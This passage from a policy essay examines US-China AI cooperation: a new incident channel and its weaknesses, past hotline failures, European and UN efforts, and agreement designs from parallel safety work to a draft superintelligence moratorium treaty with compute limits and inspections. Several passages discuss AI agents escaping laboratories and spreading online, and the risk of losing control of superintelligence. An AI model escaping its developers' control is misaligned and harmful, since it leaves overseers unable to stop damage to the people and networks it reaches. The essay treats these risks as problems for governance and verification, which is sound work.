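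Each government has to know about an accident before it can alert the other. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that Australia's government did not learn of the June breach until September. California's law gives frontier developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the reports go to a state office that does not run the channel to Beijing. In China, a company that fears punishment may delay reporting until it has a better explanation.

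Suppose a company promptly reports 60% of serious accidents to its government, the government passes on half of those reports, and the right officials abroad receive 70% of the alerts in time. Only 21% of serious accidents would then lead to a useful warning. If each step worked 90% of the time, 73% would.

A more reliable channel also changes how a government interprets the absence of an alert. Suppose that one in ten harmful intrusions by a rival's AI is deliberate, and that an attacker sends a false "accident" alert 20% of the time.

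| Share of accidents that lead to an alert | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10% | 10% |
| 73% | 3% | 25% |

The victim learns almost nothing from an alert on the unreliable channel. An alert on the reliable one is reassuring, but the victim will then find silence alarming, even if the other government is silent only because its own company has not told it anything. So the victim also needs a way to ask questions and get quick answers, even if the answer is "we do not know yet". The numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise with any channel that people had come to rely on.

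Staffing is another weakness of the channel. Bessent's Treasury pushed for it, and his counterpart in the September talks was China's chief trade negotiator. Neither man's office tests AI models or repairs hacked networks. In the United States, CAISI tests models at the Commerce Department, and the Department of Homeland Security helps defend civilian networks. In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads on AI rules, and the Ministry of State Security watches for foreign attacks. An American engineer who sent a technical warning might reach a Chinese diplomat who could not judge it. A Chinese security officer might be unwilling to discuss a vulnerability with the people he suspected of exploiting it.

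The United States and the Soviet Union made a fuller agreement during the Cold War. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Both countries therefore knew when they had to act and what they had to do. Neither the United States nor China has promised the equivalent for an AI agent loose on the internet, which might be to shut down every copy and give the victim enough information to find the ones that had spread.

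EconoTimes quotes two specialists on these gaps. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could obstruct even those.

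### When Beijing did not answer

China and the United States have tried hotlines before, agreeing in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government called it an accident caused by outdated maps, but many Chinese people never believed that explanation. President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week.

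This is a worrying precedent for the incident channel. The side responsible for the accident wanted to explain it and a communication line existed, but the explanation did not arrive quickly or persuade the victim. An intrusion by an AI agent could be even harder to explain, because its developer might not know why the agent did it.

After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. The two defense ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

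These failures had political rather than technical causes. Chinese officials often will not speak to foreigners in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a position, and a telephone does not make that happen faster. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines on principle, arguing that, like seat belts for a reckless driver, they let the United States operate closer to China with less fear of the consequences. Beijing has also used communication as leverage. It canceled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored military contacts only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

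The closest precedent in subject matter is the cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. It was much more specific than the AI channel. They promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and to respond promptly to requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, and a hotline would handle disputes over particular requests. The White House named the ministries that would take part.

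Security companies observed less Chinese commercial hacking in the following months, though it had begun to decline before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and the ministerial meetings had lapsed after a change of president and a reorganization of the talks. So even a detailed agreement with named officials can weaken within a few years, though it may have done some good by then.

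The line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, worked better partly because its use was routine. It carried written messages instead of speech, to avoid hasty replies and interpreting errors. Operators on both sides staffed it around the clock and sent regular test messages. The incident channel would be more likely to work in an emergency if its operators had already exchanged many routine messages. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in the full title of their essay, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

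There are two reasons to hope that an AI channel will do better than its predecessors. Many AI accidents will have nothing to do with Taiwan or military patrols, so answering the other side need not look like a concession. Either country could also need to explain itself, since both have companies whose AI agents may escape. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that the leaders had agreed to "make good use" of the AI dialogue mechanisms. The best early evidence that he meant it would be a Chinese official answering a routine test of the channel outside working hours.

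### Europe, Britain and global rules

Other Western governments have their own contacts with China. The EU discussed its AI rules with Beijing at a high-level digital dialogue in September 2023. In May 2024, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI governance, in which they recognized AI's benefits and risks and promised to work together internationally. Britain brought China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians, and the two governments have held talks on AI since. China also signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, although Britain and the United States refused to.

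These contacts cannot restrain the leading American companies, but they may still be useful. The EU can require safety information from both Chinese and American developers that sell powerful models in Europe, while Washington and Beijing can each refuse to give the other such information. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff that the incident channel appears to lack. A European government could also help establish what happened in an accident, although Beijing might not consider an American ally neutral.

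*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the French-organized Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, together with ten companies. The signatories promised outside tests "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

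The Paris Call therefore reaches some of the most important laboratories, even without their government. An American company could warn the other signatories about a dangerous agent before the US government decided whether to warn China. But no Chinese government office would receive that warning directly, and a company could justify withholding it by saying that the incident was not serious enough.

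The United States and China used to agree more easily on AI at the UN, and in 2024 each supported the other's General Assembly resolution. The American resolution, adopted in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither created binding duties. In August 2025 the Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026.

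The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks on September 23, 2026, a day before Trump received Xi at the White House. Two months later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global AI framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Any such framework would need American cooperation to cover most frontier AI.

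That looks unlikely under Trump. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump's main objection as the risk to innovation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken a similar position after the September summit, and Stan quotes him as supporting dialogue with China as long as it did not "drift toward global governance".

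Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but he also gives up less by taking it. A country that is behind loses little by proposing common rules, and global institutions would give China a say over a technology that American companies lead. The day before he met Trump, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). In the same speech he praised the large number of AI models that Chinese companies had produced, and he did not offer to limit them. Trump rejects global rules but has accepted a bilateral channel, so the two leaders differ more about who should make rules than about whether to slow down.

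Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, as host, has asked the group not to govern AI, so a joint text with strong rules is unlikely. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are left to that meeting, and mentions no further AI agreement. The two leaders could still make the incident channel much more useful there by naming the offices that will run it and the first incidents they must report.

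## What kind of agreement could hold?

Even a well-staffed incident channel would not stop either country from building anything. An agreement that restricted what they build would have to overcome the incentive to race, the difficulty of checking compliance and the ease of breaking a promise. The table compares five designs, from least to most demanding.

| Design | What each state gives up | Why it might comply | What the other must check |
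|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing practice | Some know-how | Safer models help it whatever the other does | Nothing |
| Limits on specific uses | A few kinds of attack | It fears the same attack in return | Who carried out an attack |
| Conditional commitments | Some speed, as long as the other does too | A breach would end the other's restraint | Whether the condition still holds |
| Compute limits | Its largest training runs | A breach would bring penalties or a new race | Chips and what they compute |
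| Moratorium | All progress toward superintelligence | It fears extinction, and a breach would bring penalties | Chips, computations and research |

### Acting in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls the least demanding design "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two exchange warnings and testing methods but do not bargain, so neither makes a promise it could break. The talks would also show each side how well the other understands a risk, because that understanding is hard to fake in front of experts.

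Sheehan thinks even an adversary should probably be given a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this if a government fears catastrophe enough. Suppose two otherwise equal states are racing, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and only the United States has the technique. It cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 11%, raises capability by 0.02 and does not slow development. The United States then gains by sharing it if losing control would be at least 2.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

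MacCarthy and Schonander of the Brookings Institution adopt Sheehan's idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) and add rules for the talks. They want senior officials and technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls, restrictions on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Their example of success is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each country would have kept humans in control of these weapons anyway, so the leaders negotiated only when and how to say so.

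MacCarthy and Schonander were partly arguing against two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and the theft of models. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's plan was too much for the next round of talks. About ten weeks later the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel, which is half of what he proposed, but they have not agreed on any red lines.

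Others also doubt that the two countries are ready for arms control. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected the arms control framework at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public.

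Modest steps may also keep larger ones possible. A RAND paper from May 2026, summarized in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), proposes five lines of effort to keep cooperation possible. Its premise is that the United States benefits from keeping the option of working with China later, even if it does not want to now.

At Tsinghua, Xiao proposes more concrete arrangements:

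- voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and agreed categories of protected infrastructure
- a joint technical working group on testing, incident reports and the release of new models
- emergency contact points between named agencies, which could grow into a crisis mechanism
- meetings online or in third countries, where researchers can speak without risking future travel or trouble for their employers.

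Xiao criticizes Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda for them. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington's November rule on remote access to chips was such a restriction.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which U.S. and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But a narrow scope does not protect a dialogue from wider disputes. Beijing canceled the maritime talks, along with other dialogues, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

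All these proposals work best for measures that a state would want to take anyway. Testing a model before release can be worthwhile for a state even if its rival tests nothing, but much of the benefit of slowing down for a year depends on the rival doing the same. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel may not be enough.

### Promises about use

Xiao's negative lists would be a first step beyond parallel action, because each government would give up something it might want to do. A more formal version would be a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Both countries depend on these systems, so each has reason to fear retaliation.

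Inspectors would not have to enter data centers to check this promise, since the victim would notice most serious attacks. But the victim might not know who was responsible, especially if criminals used the same open models as the government it suspected. The promise would also cover only what governments decide to do, so no government would break it if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and shut down a hospital. Negotiators could add a duty to stop the agent and help the victim.

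### Promises with conditions

Before slowing its AI development, a state needs some assurance that others will do the same. A promise that takes effect only when the other side has made it too can provide part of that assurance. Bova and colleagues apply this condition to a windfall clause, in which competitors pledge to share their gains if they win the race, so that nobody owes anything until every competitor has signed.

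In the trust dilemma used at the start, a state that holds back alone gets −1.2, so holding back is worthwhile only if it is about 55% sure that its rival will too. If restraint begins only when both have signed, a state that signs gets 0 rather than −1.2 if its rival refuses to sign, and 1 if its rival signs and complies.

The danger then comes after signing, when each side has to know whether the other is still complying. Suppose that inspectors check every three months and wrongly report a breach 5% of the time. If one report ends the agreement, it has a 66% chance of lasting two years even if both sides comply fully. If the agreement ends only when an independent second check confirms the breach, the chance rises to 98%. But the second check would also give a state that really was cheating more time. The other state could reduce that risk by suspending part of its restraint after the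 first report and the rest after the second.

Smaller steps also help. A state that delays one training run by a month, then waits for its rival to do the same, risks much less than one that stops all training for a year. Small steps don't offer this protection if a month could decide the race, so such exchanges are easier to begin early.

Sheehan opposes bargaining of this kind, at least over chips. He argues that a country will not do good safety work as a half-hearted concession, and that the United States should walk away if that is all China offers. This is a good reason not to trade chips for safety tests, because outsiders cannot easily tell a careful test from a careless one. It is a weaker reason not to agree to a mutual pause, since a government can stop a training run even if it is not committed to AI safety.

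### Sharing the gains

An agreement would be under less strain if losing the race cost less. Bova and colleagues add the windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Both sides value what it gives away at a fraction 1 − w of what it would be worth to the winner. The pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

and multiplies the value of a safe outcome to the winner by 1 − τw. The pledge therefore makes victory less valuable but disaster less likely.

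Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain by joining, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two sides that know each other's strength, with an enmity of 1, μ = 1 and w = 0.2. A safe victory without a pledge is worth 1.

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | 45% | 0.36 |
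| All | 0% | 0.80 |

Each side does best by pledging to share the whole prize, because neither then has any reason to cut safety. Even if the shared prize were worth only a fifth as much as outright victory, both would rather pledge all of it than none.

The result assumes that the winner can divide the whole prize. Profits, medicines and access to AI systems are fairly easy to share, but military superiority is not. If half the prize were military power that nobody could give away, the two sides could pledge only the other half, and the risk would stay at 45%.

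Bova and colleagues also find that firms seldom want to leave the pledge once they learn who is ahead. To guard against a winner who refuses to pay, states could share benefits from the start, for instance by giving members access to computing power and useful AI services for as long as they comply. Each member would then have something to lose by cheating before the race ended.

### From compute limits to a moratorium

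Because better training methods would erode a compute limit, a moratorium on progress toward superintelligence has to restrict research as well.

The most detailed design for one comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially decades. The draft has 15 articles. Its main limits are these:

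| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing; developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
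| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models. States would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them under monitoring.

Scher and colleagues chose the two sets of limits to work together. A cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in a week using fast, low-precision arithmetic, but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. But if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could match that two-year run in 81 days after two years of progress, and in 27 days after three. So the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable,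 training cheaper or AI chips more efficient. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. Under it, a technical body would track chips, monitor data centers and keep the list of approved training methods. Its head could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year in each country. States would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

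If a state broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions" against members or non-members, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. A state that left to race would have a strong incentive to ignore this requirement. If it kept 100,000 H100s and each ran as fast as in the 16-chip example, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as giving each side off-switches for the other's chips or moving important hardware to third countries.

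### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this treaty does not exist, so they sketch a path toward it in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare some uses of AI off limits, including first use of AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and data centers.
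3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect and spreads to other countries.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Under this scheme, the two governments have started on the first two stages. The Lima statement put one use of AI off limits, and the incident channel could become a secure line between experts. But neither government gives notice of training runs. Such notice would also show who was ahead, which can make a close race between hostile rivals more dangerous if limits don't follow soon.

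The hardest step is from the second stage to the third, when the countries would have to slow down for the first time. Success with hotlines and reports would show that officials could work together, but not that their governments would accept a slowdown.

### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concentrated their draft on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could, a treaty would also have to control how people used existing models, which might be impossible to check. Progress since then has weakened the draft's assumption about models' abilities, and by September 2026 Dario Amodei was writing that AI was helping to build its successors. The research ban would cover work done by AI, but inspectors would have to distinguish a model designing better algorithms from one writing ordinary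 software. A treaty signed now would need much more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

The draft also has a serious weakness in its voting rules. The Executive Council acts only by consensus and initially has two members. If the United States suspected a secret data center in China, the Chinese member could block the inspection and any finding of a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Without an inspection, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and on protective actions, which the draft lets a state take without the council's approval. If it attacked the data center, it could then block a ruling that the attack was unjustified. China would have little reason to feel safer under such a treaty, and neither would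 the United States if the roles were reversed.

Other critics fear that a treaty like this would help authoritarian governments, because it would put AI hardware in a few monitored places and require states to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would keep the new powers narrow and make several countries share them. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time to prevent a distant danger.

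Another objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be safe to rely on. They concede that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they want a treaty that allows for a longer one in case the problem turns out to be hard. That is sensible planning, though a state asked to stop for decades will look much harder for a way out than one asked to stop for five years.

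Finally, the case for the draft depends on leaders believing that extinction is a real possibility. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk should be enough to persuade them, but leaders would first have to accept that the risk is that high, and many do not. A less demanding agreement could work with leaders who worried only about hackers or accidents, but it would do little to reduce the danger of superintelligence.

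### Three precedents

Negotiations over nuclear and biological weapons offer some evidence about which designs last.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let scientists from the other bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for checking compliance, and the treaty took effect. The joint technical work removed an obstacle to an agreement, though it did not create the wish for one.

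This is the best argument for building AI verification tools before anyone is ready to sign a treaty. But in 1988 both sides were measuring a single physical quantity, and the explosion shook the ground for thousands of kilometers, whereas a training run makes no such signal. Unlike the 150-kiloton limit, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would also loosen over time, because that much computation produces a better model each year.

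The American decision to share ideas about nuclear-weapon locks shows how a state can gain by making its rival's weapons safer. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between experts helped make this possible. The United States later considered similar help for China and Pakistan, but the lack of such contact hindered this. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

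The same thing could happen with AI, since an army is more likely to use a system that it considers reliable. The comparison fails in other ways, because research into how AI models work has sometimes led to more efficient models, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND therefore prefers exchanges about risk management and incident reporting over technical cooperation. It suggests that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

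The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of an agreement without inspections. After it took effect in 1975, a state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia acknowledged the program in 1992.

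So a state can break an unverified promise on a huge scale for more than a decade, even when the promise bans a weapon that could hurt that state. The case also supports the draft treaty's protection for whistleblowers and shows why a suspect should not be able to veto an investigation. The comparison with AI is imperfect because biological weapons work is harder to detect. A biological laboratory can be small and uses much of the same equipment as a vaccine maker, whereas frontier AI still needs thousands of specialized chips. If better methods reduced that number far enough, AI development would also become hard to detect.

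### Keeping promises at home

American presidents can choose between an agreement that is quick to make and one that is harder to abandon. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, but Donald Trump left that agreement less than three years later. Senate approval does not guarantee that a treaty will last either. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the Senate-approved treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it.

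Congress would also have to pass a law to implement an AI treaty, as it did in 1998 when it required American companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the government took over privately owned chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. An implementing law would make an American promise more credible, because a new president could not repeal it without Congress.

An agreement depends on officials as well as laws. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that scattered responsibilities can prevent cooperation even when leaders want it, and that the United States has the added problem of replacing its senior officials every four years. An agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models and act on the results.

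The Chinese Communist Party can order companies to stop a project without waiting for a vote or a court, so it could probably carry out an agreement faster than Washington. It could also order a secret exception, which few insiders would dare to report. A Chinese negotiator can learn about many American disputes from the newspapers, but outsiders often do not know who in Beijing is making a decision or what information they have. *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to these questions for American officials.

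A government could make its own restraint easier by planning for it in advance. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what the United States should do if it puts AGI development under direct government control. She recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of a new model, a team to prepare for crises with rivals, and a project to build verification tools. A government that controlled AGI development would find it easier to keep a promise to pause, because it would no longer have to restrain several competing companies. But Beijing might see a centralized AGI project as an attempt to dominate the world.

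As long as private companies build frontier AI, they will have strong reasons to lobby against any limit that makes their chips and data centers less valuable. The draft treaty would reduce their losses by letting them keep their hardware and sell access to existing models. They may also prefer a rule that covers their foreign competitors too over one that covers only them. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because they would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out. AI companies would give up much more, since the limit would apply to their main product.

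Other countries could prevent an agreement from working or help to enforce it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap world production of AI chips, so both companies could lose income under rules that Washington and Beijing had written. Their governments would be more likely to cooperate if they had seats on the council.

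Taiwan could not easily join an agreement with China, because Beijing does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

These suppliers would have more power over the United States than over China. If they stopped deliveries to punish a breach, American companies would soon run short of new chips, while China already has to manage without the best chips and machines. To influence China, they would have to offer to sell it more, and the US government would have to agree.
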